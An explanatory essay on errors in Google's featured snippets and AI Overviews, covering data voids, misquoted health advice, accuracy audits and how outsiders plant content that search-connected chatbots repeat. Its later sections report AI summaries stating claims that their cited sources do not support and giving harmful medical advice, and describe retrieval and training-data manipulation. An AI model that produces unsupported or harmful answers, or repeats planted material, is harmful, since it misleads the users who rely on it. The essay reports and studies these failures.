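A person writes and checks the text of a crisis notice before users see it. Google's software copied featured snippets from web pages without such a check. In 2017 Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* estimated that Google showed nearly a billion of them a day, far more than people could vet. Most were fine, but the errors could be serious. When Google released AI Overviews in May 2024, similar mistakes appeared within two weeks.

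### How Google picked the text

Google's software searched the pages that ranked highly in the ordinary results for a passage that seemed to answer the question. If the match scored high enough, the software copied the passage into a box above the links. Ranking took some account of a page's authority, but the choice of passage depended largely on how well the text fitted the question, so the box could show a false statement that fitted well.

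In a harmless example Google gave in 2018, a search for "are reptiles good pets" brought up an answer box with a passage in favor of reptiles as pets, while "are reptiles bad pets" brought up a passage against them. Each passage was the closest match for its question.

Another search, for how the Romans told time at night, produced a box about sundials. Many pages mentioned that the Romans used sundials, so the software rated that answer highly for how they told time in general. Fewer pages discussed the night, so it gave the general answer instead. The page it quoted also contained the right answer, water clocks, but the software had not picked that part.

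Google also had boxes that drew on its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts from sources such as Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook. The Outline called these boxes very reliable. Google cited a 2017 test by Stone Temple, a marketing agency, that found 97.4 percent of Google's answers accurate. The test covered featured snippets and Knowledge Graph facts together, so the snippets alone were probably less accurate.

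### False sources

In early 2017 Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, was lecturing on the Ku Klux Klan when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely. Another student checked on a phone and announced that Harding and four other presidents had belonged. The student's source was a box at the top of Google's results that listed them as members.

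The Outline traced the list to Trent Online, a Nigerian news site, which had taken it from iloveblackpeople.net. The article cited only a Christian nationalist writer and the Klan's website. According to the museum in Harding's former home, the Klan had made up the story about him. Google had therefore put old Klan propaganda in the most prominent place on the page.

Days later, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of wiretapping him, and people began asking Google whether Obama was planning a coup. Danny Sullivan, the founder of Search Engine Land, tried the question and got a box saying that Obama was. Anyone reading the results on a screen could scroll down to an ABC News story debunking the rumor, but Google's smart speaker, Google Home, read out only the box.

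Google later said that it had not given enough weight to authority on "such rare and fringe queries". This plausibly explains both cases. No president was in the Klan, so few historians write pages about which ones were, and most of the text that matches the question comes from people who claim that some were.

A reliable page could also supply a false answer. In 2014 Google showed an answer box calling Obama the king of the United States. After Search Engine Land reported the mistake, Google's software replaced the source with Search Engine Land's own article, which contained the same words. The box was still there in 2017.

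Users could report a bad snippet through a feedback link, but Sullivan thought the people who saw one might not report it. Someone who asks whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to read that he is, and people who would object rarely run that search.

### False premises and missing context

Answer boxes were sometimes misleading even when the source page was accurate. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" returned a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's death. Everything in the box was true, but answering with a date implied that Snoopy had killed him. The software had presumably treated a page about the assassination as a near-match, much as it did with the sundials, and ignored Snoopy's name in the query.

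A more dangerous mistake was discovered in 2021. Google's answer box on how to deal with a seizure presented a list of things not to do as instructions, according to Robertson, in *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln* (2022). This can happen if, for example, a first-aid page lists "hold the person down" and "put anything in their mouth" under the heading "Do not", and the software copies the list without the heading.

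Leaving out a condition can do similar harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in the UK who had been in contact with an infected person had to isolate for ten days, even if they tested negative. Business Insider's *Google offered snippets of incorrect guidance to UK users on self-isolating* reported that Google answered a related question by telling users that a negative test ended their isolation. Google took the sentence from government guidance, where it applied only to people isolating because they had symptoms.

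Giving more weight to authority would not have prevented these errors, since an official page is as easy to misquote as any other.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) used it for searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search engine ranks whatever exists, so a poor page can reach the top when there is little to rank. The paper's mildest example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. The first page of results consisted mostly of automatically generated weather and directory pages, and someone with a little skill could probably have gotten a new website onto it.

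The top of the page matters because people rarely look further. On Bing, fewer than 3 percent of searches led someone to the second page of results.

Golebiewski and boyd described three kinds of data void, one of which opens when news breaks. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People online quickly tried to link the attack to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek ran a headline about the claim that ended "According to Far-Right Media", but search engines cut off that ending, so users saw only the claim that Antifa was responsible. The case combined a data void with the kind of lost context that produced the seizure advice.

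Another kind forms around a phrase that only one side uses. Before the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, he searched for "black on white crime" and found page after page of racist material, because few other people had written pages using that phrase. News coverage after the murders gave search engines better pages to show, and white nationalists then moved to a different phrase.

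The third kind reflects ordinary prejudice, without anyone exploiting it. An image search for "CEO" mostly returned white men, partly because photo agencies labeled their pictures that way.

Golebiewski and boyd argued that removing bad pages would not solve the problem, because new ones could take their place. Someone has to write good pages to fill the void. A search engine can do little to get those pages written, but it can avoid showing one of the few existing pages in an answer box.

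### How much people believed the boxes

A wrong answer box would matter less if users checked it against the links underneath. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) tested this with 96 people in the UK. Participants said whether each of four medical treatments works, such as melatonin for jet lag, before and after looking at a page of search results. The researchers picked questions that most people were unsure about. Each participant saw a different kind of page for each question.

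| Page of results | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet contradicting the first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

An incorrect snippet cut the number of people with the right answer from 60 to 31, although nine other results were on the page. It also raised people's average confidence from 3.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, the same level as with a correct snippet. Participants rated the incorrect snippets as more credible than the correct ones.

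Some of the paper's test statistics are larger than 96 people could produce, so its significance tests appear to count each answer ten times, once for every result on the page. With each person counted once, the drop after an incorrect snippet is still far too large to be due to chance. The small declines on the pages with no snippet or a contradicting one could easily be due to chance.

Participants could not open the pages, which ruled out the most obvious way of checking a snippet. They also had no personal stake in the answers, and someone deciding on their own treatment might take more care.

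In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) let people open the linked pages and asked about questions with no single right answer, such as whether students should wear uniforms. The 182 participants, who started without strong views, tended to move toward the snippet's position and adopt its kind of reasoning. For example, a snippet arguing that uniforms improve grades made people more likely to give practical reasons for their view. Because every results page had a snippet as its first result, the study can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of being at the top.

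### What Google had changed by 2022

The simplest remedy was for Google to stop showing snippets. Sullivan thought this unlikely because snippets gave Google Home an advantage over its rivals. For example, Google's speaker could tell him whether guinea pigs can eat grapes, but Amazon's could not. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft relied more on databases and vetted sources, so their assistants made fewer embarrassing mistakes but answered fewer questions.

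Google instead made several narrower changes. It removed snippets that broke its rules, which now cover unsupported claims that accuse people of serious wrongdoing. That rule would apply to both the Klan list and the coup. After the failures of 2017, Google also gave its quality raters more examples of hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories. The raters' work helped its systems determine when to withhold the box.

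In August 2022 Google announced a check for agreement among sources. Many snippets have a callout, which gives the answer in a few words of larger type. Google's MUM model compared the callout with other high-quality pages, even if they worded the fact differently. Google's example was a search for how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, which had once brought up a box highlighting the distance from Pluto.

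The check covered only the passage's callout, and Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google did not use agreement to rank pages. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, told reporters that the check "doesn't establish something is trustworthy". It compared a claim with pages that Google already considered good, so it could catch a detail that differed from those pages but not a mistake they shared.

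Google also trained its systems to recognize false premises, and showed 40 percent fewer snippets in those cases. Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* reported that the changes also helped with "People also ask", the list of related questions that draws on the same snippets. Google did not say how often false premises had triggered snippets before, but a 40 percent cut left 60 percent of them.

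Google extended its content advisories to cover data voids. It had introduced the advisories in April 2020 for fast-moving news, and now also showed one when it had little confidence in the results as a whole. The notice read, "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search", and the results still appeared below it.

Nayak acknowledged that neither the agreement check nor the false-premise training would have caught the seizure advice. Catching it required software that copied enough of the surrounding text, which Google was still working on. Birkun and Gautam found in *Dr. Google's advice on first aid* that Google's answers on health emergencies seldom followed first-aid guidelines in full.

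### Eating rocks and gluing pizza

Soon after Google released AI Overviews, users found that the LLM-written summaries recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google said at the end of May that practically no one had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web pages treated the question seriously. Google called this a data void. One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The AI Overview linked to that page and repeated the joke as fact.

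The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google said that forums often provide useful first-hand information, but that some of its summaries had picked up sarcastic or trolling posts. It said the model had misinterpreted the language of a page in a small number of other cases. It also said that many of the screenshots being shared were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

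Google then made more than a dozen changes. Each cause of failure it described had already appeared in featured snippets, and most of the new remedies resembled earlier ones.

| Cause | Featured snippets | AI Overviews in May 2024 | Remedy for snippets | Remedy for AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or joking source | Presidents in the Klan; a Monty Python joke | Glue on pizza; eating rocks | More weight on authority | Less use of forum posts, satire and humor |
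| False or absurd premise | Snoopy and Lincoln | Eating rocks | 40% fewer boxes | Better detection, and no overview |
| Data void | Obama's "coup" | Eating rocks | Content advisories, or no box | Tighter limits on triggering |
| Misread page | Seizure advice | A few cases, with no examples given | Work on capturing context | Unspecified improvements |

Some of the protections carried over directly. Google said it had integrated the model with its main ranking systems and used established processes to remove summaries that broke its rules. It also continued to control which searches triggered a summary, restricting AI Overviews where they had not proved helpful and refining its limits on health searches. It already aimed to show none for hard news.

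The data void explains why a joke ranked so highly, but not why Google chose to answer. After its changes in 2022, Google could detect some false premises and could tell when a whole page of results was poor. Both systems seem relevant to a question about how many rocks to eat, but Google did not mention either in its account. They may have failed to flag the question, or Google may not have applied them to the new feature.

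Google also said its tests found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, but it published no accuracy figure for either. It reported content policy violations on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that brought up an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure is not an error rate and would leave out a wrong date for a battle, along with most of the mistakes described in this section.

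### What combining pages added

Featured snippets quote a web page, so a reader who doubts one can open the page and find the sentence. AI Overviews introduced new kinds of error because they generate new text, which may not match any of their sources.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes several errors from a 2026 investigation by The New York Times. For a question about when the Bob Marley Museum opened, Google's summary gave 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed. A snippet could also have given the wrong year, but the mistake would have come from one page. The summary showed readers a single date with no sign that its sources conflicted.

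For another question, Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. Copying a snippet from that list would have been safer than summarizing, because the snippet would have contained his name. The summaries can also change between identical searches made seconds apart, so a user who reports a mistake may not be able to reproduce it.

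Combining pages can help too. In 2018 Google was considering showing several snippets at once so that a question about reptiles as pets would not get a one-sided answer. A summary can give both sides in a paragraph, and a model that processes eight pages is more likely to detect that one is an outlier.

AI summaries also changed who was responsible for the text. When reporters asked about the Klan box in 2017, Google replied that the text in its snippets came from other sites. It can hardly say the same of sentences its own model generated. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

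AI summaries repeated some of the older failures. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, found that the summaries still supported some false stories. The summaries also repeated the error of reversing advice. The Verge's *Google pulls AI overviews for some medical searches* (2026) described one that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the exact opposite of the right advice. Google then removed its summaries for some medical searches, much as it had withheld snippets after earlier complaints.

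### How accurate AI Overviews were in 2026

Google's AI Overviews now reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), so even a low error rate affects many users. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the error rate. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 factual questions, each with one undisputed answer, and entered the questions into Google. One AI model checked whether each summary gave the right answer, and another checked every claim in the summary against the passages Google cited.

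The summaries were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91 percent of the time in February 2026 with Gemini 3. But *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that, of the 1,609 Gemini 3 summaries Oumi could fully assess, only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages. Another 52 percent were correct but included at least one unsupported claim.

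Oumi also compared the two models on the same questions, but only 158 had usable results from both. Accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent with the newer model, a gain of about eight questions, which could be chance. The share of summaries that were correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent, or by about 22 questions, which is better evidence of a real change. These results suggest that the newer model was at least as good at answering correctly but worse at showing where its answers came from.

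Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA contained errors, and that its questions did not reflect what people search for.

The last point is the strongest, because OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of its older models had answered it wrong, which makes the questions harder than everyday searches. In an interview for Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the objection "somewhat valid" but added that outside tests were essential because companies have a conflict of interest.

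The other objections are weaker. Google preferred its own corrected version of the question set, but Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about 3 percentage points. Oumi also checked a sample of its automatic judgments by hand. Its model for detecting unsupported claims made few mistakes in 25 correct summaries, although that is a small sample.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, avoided the problem of artificial questions by using real searches. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 searches that were trending in the US. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches, but for 64.7 percent of those worded as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest.

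Google was more cautious on some subjects, showing summaries for 7.5 percent of searches about politics. But the rate rose to 32.1 percent on April 2, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission. A launch may not be hard news as Google defines it, but data voids appear on busy news days.

Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11 percent of the claims lacked proper support. For 7 percent, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for 1.4 percent, the cited pages disagreed with one another. The remaining 2.7 percent contradicted a page that Google had cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

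The true rate is probably lower. The researchers did not read posts on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which Google often cites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather forecasts also counted as unsupported because the cited pages had changed before the researchers fetched them.

Oumi's figure for unsupported claims was much higher, at about a third. Part of the gap probably comes from the harder questions. Oumi also compared each claim only with the short passage that Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported only in Oumi's test. The 11 percent figure is more relevant for a user willing to read the whole page.

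Both figures measure whether sources support a summary, not whether it is true. The summary about eating rocks was faithful to its source, so it would have done well on both tests. Xu and colleagues therefore also scored the credibility of the websites that Google cited. On average, these sites scored higher than the first-page links as a whole, but slightly lower than the top link alone. Better sources did little to make the summaries more faithful, so Google has to work on credibility and faithfulness separately.

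These studies don't support precise estimates of how many wrong answers people see. The Times calculated that Google gave tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on five trillion searches a year, but this assumes that every search shows an AI Overview. If only 13.7 percent did, as in the trending sample, the total would be about 7 million an hour. Even that estimate applies an error rate from unusually hard questions to ordinary ones. Both studies also predate Gemini 3.5, which Google launched in May 2026.

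Google's claim that AI Overviews are as accurate as featured snippets is hard to check. The accuracy figures, 91 percent for the summaries and 97.4 percent for the older boxes, come from tests with different questions, nine years apart. A fair comparison would test both features on the same questions and count the wrong answers, including those where Google should have shown no box.

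## Did health questions keep the stricter standards of search?

Oumi tested AI Overviews on facts such as names and dates. A wrong dose of medicine might do far more harm than a wrong opening year for a museum. Google had long held pages about health to a higher standard than pages about subjects like museums, and it wrote that standard down for the people who rate its search results.

### What Google expected of a health page

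Google classes health as a "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topic, one where a bad page could do serious harm. Its handbook for quality raters, *General Guidelines* (2019), had a section on YMYL. In July 2022 Google redefined YMYL mainly by how much harm a page could do, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* (2022).

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) treats YMYL as a matter of degree. Advice on when to go to the emergency room clearly qualifies, advice on how often to replace a toothbrush might, and advice on how often to wash jeans doesn't. Raters who are unsure can ask whether a careful person would look for an expert or be content to ask a friend.

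Google's raters judge a page by the experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust behind it. Trust matters most. It covers accuracy, honesty and safety, and the other three help raters assess it. Experience means the writer has lived through what the page describes, expertise means knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means people treat the writer or site as a go-to source. For example, a forum where liver cancer patients describe how they cope with treatment can earn a high rating, but Google wants any page that compares treatments and their survival times to come from experts.

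A rater judging a page about taking too much ibuprofen would find out who runs the site and look up its reputation. A hospital's page would probably get a high rating. A page with no indication of who runs it could get the lowest rating, even if the dose it gave was correct.

A second score measures how well a result meets the searcher's need. Medical information can earn one of the top two grades only if it is accurate and fits established medical consensus, unless the searcher clearly wants an alternative view. Google also warns raters that a short answer to some YMYL questions could be misleading, although it puts short answers at the top of its own results page.

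### What a rating changes

Google had about 16,000 raters in 2023, all employed by outside firms, according to its public overview of the program, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). A side-by-side test of a change to the ranking software might use a few hundred searches. Google also tries changes on a small share of real users, usually starting at 0.1 percent or less.

If raters prefer results that place hospital pages above supplement shops, Google may launch the change that produced them, which would affect millions of pages no rater has seen. But a rater who gives one hospital's page the top score does not move that page, because ratings "don't directly influence ranking" (Google, 2023). They influence it indirectly, since Google also uses them as examples of good and bad results when it improves its systems.

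Human ratings usually have a more direct effect on an LLM. In the standard method, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. It gives each reply a score, r, and predicts their choice between replies A and B as follows:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73 percent. The developer then trains the LLM to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

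Search ratings help Google choose among pages that other people have written, while ratings in LLM training change what the model writes. If raters are too easily impressed by confident writing, Google may rank confident pages higher, but an LLM learns to write more confidently itself, including about medicine.

A chatbot's reply is also harder to rate than a web page. A search rater with no medical training can look up who published a page and what others think of the publisher. A chatbot's reply has no author with a reputation, so the rater has to judge the medical claims directly.

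### What Google reused for its AI products

Google carried its search guidelines over directly to AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* reported that Google added AI Overview examples to its handbook for search raters in September 2025. A Google spokesperson called this a minor update that made "no change to our rating guidance" (Search Engine Land, *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025). Google apparently thought its existing standards were adequate for text written by an LLM.

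Google's standards for rating search results are an imperfect fit for AI-written health summaries. When an answer appears on the results page itself, raters judge how well it meets the searcher's need mainly from the text in the box. But any page-quality score, which covers expertise and trust, always applies to the linked page. If Google treats AI Overviews like its other answer boxes, raters check the summary for accuracy but apply the full trust criteria only to its sources. Google does not appear to have published a minimum score that a health summary must reach before users see it.

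The public record on Bard, Google's first chatbot, and its successor Gemini covers the workers more than the guidelines. Bloomberg's *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated* (2023) reported that contract workers, some at the data company Appen, were checking Bard's answers on subjects including medication doses. Appen had also supplied Google with search raters, so some people may have done both jobs.

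In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting contractors skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise and told them instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but helped measure how well its systems worked, which is close to how it describes search ratings. If that is accurate, these ratings differ less from search ratings than LLM training in general does. But asking people to rate medical answers they do not fully understand seems inconsistent with a standard based on expertise.

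### Medical advice from voice assistants

Voice assistants had set a low standard for health answers. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 54 people used Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant to solve assigned medical problems. The participants asked questions in their own words until they decided what to do or gave up.

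Participants reached a decision in only 168 of 394 tasks because the assistants so often gave them nothing to act on. In 49 tasks (29 percent of those with a decision and 12 percent of the total), the action they chose could have harmed a patient, and in 27 it could have been fatal. Only eight participants used a voice assistant regularly, and practiced users might have done better.

The assistants' failures to answer therefore gave people some accidental protection. A system that answers nearly every question lacks that protection, so a larger share of its answers has to be right for it to be as safe.

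### Old and new answer boxes on pregnancy and baby care

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) entered 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care into Google in April 2025. About two-thirds came from real Bing searches. The rest were yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether it is safe or unsafe for infants to have juice. The researchers judged the answers by hand.

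| | AI Overviews | Featured snippets | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of searches where it appeared | 84% | 32.5% | Not reported |
| Highly relevant to the question | 97% | 89% | Not tested |
| Suggested consulting a health professional | 11% | 7% | Not tested |
| Low-credibility sources, among the most-cited sites | 17% | 9% | 35% |

Both boxes appeared on 322 pages of results and were inconsistent with each other on about a third of them (33 percent in the paper's summary, 32.3 percent in its detailed results). Only about six pairs were direct contradictions, including one about whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. About 60 pairs disagreed on a number, such as an age or a length of time. The rest differed in other ways, such as in how serious they made a risk sound, or because one box had misunderstood the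 question.

The 33 percent figure therefore counts both dangerous and fairly trivial conflicts, and it does not show which box was wrong. It covers only pages with both boxes, so it is not an error rate for AI Overviews. Readers who skimmed would have seen more disagreement, because the highlighted parts of the two boxes conflicted 41 percent of the time.

The safeguard figures are low, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which answers should suggest seeing a doctor. A parent who asks when babies start to smile probably doesn't need that suggestion. AI Overviews firmly advised consulting a professional more often on the reworded yes-or-no questions, 13 to 21 percent of the time depending on the version. Such advice was also rare in featured snippets, which included it slightly less often than AI Overviews did.

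Earlier, featured snippets could give opposite answers depending on whether someone asked if reptiles were good pets or bad pets. The researchers looked for a similar problem in 118 questions where all three versions of the question produced an AI Overview. The tone of the summary did not significantly follow the tone of the question, but the result was close enough to the usual cutoff for statistical significance that a modest effect is possible.

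In the code of the results pages, the researchers also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but not shown to users. Of these, 16 percent had little to do with the question, compared with about 1 percent of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google was evidently withholding some poor summaries after its model had written them, much as it had withheld poor snippets.

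### A test against physicians' standards

For the paper *Does the Citation Matter?*, researchers at Northwestern University entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written a scoring guide for each question, listing what a good reply should contain and avoid.

An AI Overview appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions. This probably overstates how often people see one when they search about health, because half the questions were longer than about 30 words. The 84 percent that Hu and colleagues found for shorter questions may be closer, although it covers only pregnancy and baby care and is more than a year older.

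The researchers compared the pages each summary cited with the top five ordinary results. The summaries cited only 44.4 percent of those results, even though summaries with citations averaged 8.5 each. The summaries relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more government and academic health sites.

The cited pages scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, but the gaps were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers scored the pages with software that they had compared with human judgments on only three questions. Hu and colleagues had found fewer low-credibility sources behind AI Overviews than among the ordinary links, but they counted links from the whole results page, which is an easier comparison than the top five.

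Support for individual statements was much weaker. A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated 56.7 percent, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 percent. A fifth of all statements in the summaries were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary recommended keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

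The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grade the summaries against the physicians' scoring guides:

score = points earned / total positive points available

Suppose a guide gives 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viruses and 5 for listing warning signs, and takes away 8 for recommending leftover antibiotics. A summary that only gives the explanation scores 7/12, or 58 percent. If it also recommends leftover antibiotics, it scores −1/12, or about −8 percent. (This guide is invented.)

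On average, the summaries earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They scored 54.2 percent on accuracy and 21.6 percent on completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were also for leaving something out, with only 11 percent lost for stating something wrong.

A low score therefore does not mean that most of the advice was false. The physicians wrote their guides for chatbot replies, which tend to be somewhat longer than AI Overviews, so the summaries lost some points for being short. But a short answer about health can mislead, as Google warns in its handbook.

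The most worrying result is that 22.2 percent of summaries made at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had said to avoid. This figure covers the 2,065 questions with a usable summary for which physicians had named such a claim. For example, a summary might recommend checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Google's summaries did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency for 94.9 percent of 413 questions. They failed to do so for about 21 questions, and a missed emergency can be fatal.

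These scores depend on automated grading. In a sample of 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, which makes it a reasonable grader but also shows how much doctors disagree. The researchers collected all the results over three days, and Google often changes its summaries.

The comparisons by risk are less reliable because the researchers assigned risk to broad themes, not to individual questions. High-risk questions got the highest scores for accuracy and completeness, 52.4 percent compared with 26.7 percent for low-risk ones, but they included the emergency questions, on which the summaries did especially well. Without the points for referring people to care, the high-risk score fell to 35.9 percent.

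The study's larger gap is that it does not show whether health standards have fallen. The researchers compared the sources of AI Overviews with ordinary results, but did not grade the ordinary results or featured snippets against the physicians' guides. A single hospital page might have scored higher than 38.2 percent or left out even more.

### What Google removed in 2026

The Guardian's investigation in January 2026 found that omissions could matter in ordinary searches too. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports that people who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests got numerical ranges. The summaries did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with a worrying result could have concluded that they were healthy, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches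 after Guardian investigation* (2026). Travel Tomorrow reports that the Guardian also found "completely wrong" answers about women's cancer tests.

Google replied that many of the examples came from "incomplete screenshots", and that the summaries it could review linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It still removed AI Overviews for at least two searches about liver tests. It told The Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals and that it works on broad improvements.

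Android Authority reported that Google had removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for all health searches. This works more like a blocklist than a health standard, so a patient who worded the question differently might still have seen a summary. The removals did not lead Google to drop summaries from health searches in general, since AI Overviews appeared for nearly all of the Northwestern researchers' questions eight months later.

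### Did Google drop the standard?

Google seems to have kept its health standard for ranking pages but extended it only partly to generated text. Its raters still apply the standard to pages, it hides some poor summaries, and its summaries usually direct people with an emergency to get care. The older answer boxes were not especially cautious either, since featured snippets included advice to see a professional even less often than AI Overviews did.

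Google defended its AI Overviews partly by pointing to their reputable sources. That defense is sensible for ordinary search, where a reader who opens a hospital's page gets the hospital's own advice. But an AI Overview can cite the hospital and still contain something the hospital never said.

*Does the Citation Matter?* found almost no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate and complete the summary was. Summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or that Google's system may find citations to fit an answer it has already written. Errors in the automated measures could have hidden a real link, and the researchers found a weak one for shorter questions. But if either explanation is right, ranking trustworthy pages highly does little to make the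 summary reliable.

Google has also become less reluctant to answer. In the pregnancy and baby-care searches, AI Overviews appeared more than twice as often as featured snippets. Showing no answer box was once Google's bluntest protection, and Google now uses it less on a subject where its own handbook warns about short answers.

The Northwestern researchers want Google to turn off AI Overviews when a health question is too complex or risky, or to refer the user to a doctor instead. The referral option matters for emergencies, which are among the riskiest questions but also the ones that the summaries handled best. Removing those summaries without a referral would take away some of the most useful advice in AI Overviews.

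## Can outsiders still plant the answer a machine gives?

Most errors in Google's health summaries seem to have been accidents. Other wrong answers reach users because somebody put them on the web for software to find. People did this to search engines long before chatbots could search the web.

### How people steered search results

Besides counting links, Google uses a link's clickable words as evidence of what the linked page is about. In 2003 bloggers exploited this by linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography. The biography became Google's top result for the phrase, although the phrase appeared nowhere in it. People called this kind of prank a Google bomb.

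The prank worked because few pages were competing for those words. The same links would have had little effect on a search like "president". In January 2007 Google changed its software to counter Google bombs, and the original search then mostly brought up articles about the prank.

Businesses used links the same way to make money. In 2011 The New York Times reported that links on many unrelated websites had helped J.C. Penney, a department store chain, rank at or near the top for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". Google then pushed the store's pages far down the results.

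Other companies wrote pages for questions that nobody had answered well. Demand Media, which ran the advice site eHow, used software to find these questions in search data and paid writers a small fee per article. The articles filled data voids, though often badly. A 2011 change to Google's ranking, known as Panda, demoted sites with a lot of thin content.

By 2022 Google could discount links that looked coordinated, penalize spam, favor sites with a good reputation, and show a notice when results were poor or changing fast. Showing results in a list also helped, because the other results might make a planted page look odd.

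### One bad source, read aloud

In December 2019 a student paramedic in Doncaster, England, asked Alexa about the cardiac cycle, the sequence of events in a heartbeat. Alexa started with an ordinary description, then said that human life was bad for the planet and urged her to kill herself. Alexa cited Wikipedia, where a vandal had apparently added the passage. Amazon said it had fixed the error.

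Favoring reputable sources would not have filtered out this vandalism, because Wikipedia is usually a reputable source. The student heard the vandalized text in the same calm voice as the rest, whereas someone looking at the article would have seen it surrounded by diagrams and references and could have checked who added it and when.

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a system uses a stored copy that contains the vandalism, it stays there until someone updates the copy.

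### Two routes into a chatbot's reply

A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into one or more queries, fetches some of the pages that come up, and passes their text to the model, which writes a reply. To influence the reply, a planted page must rank high enough to be fetched and contain something that fits the question. A new page can affect replies as soon as the search engine has indexed it. Outsiders could plant answers in featured snippets in much the same way.

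Planted text can also get into a model's training data. Developers collect web pages months before they release a model, and if many of those pages repeat a claim, the model becomes more likely to produce it. Training doesn't record which page a claim came from, so the claim can appear in a reply without a link to its source.

Marketers can quickly influence the answers of chatbots that retrieve web pages. For example, a software company might publish a list of the ten best accounting programs and put its own first. A chatbot asked for recommendations may find the list and repeat the ranking without mentioning who wrote it. Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reported that Google's John Mueller, asked about lists like these, advised against such tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch up, which implies that some still worked in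 October 2026.

### The hot dog champion

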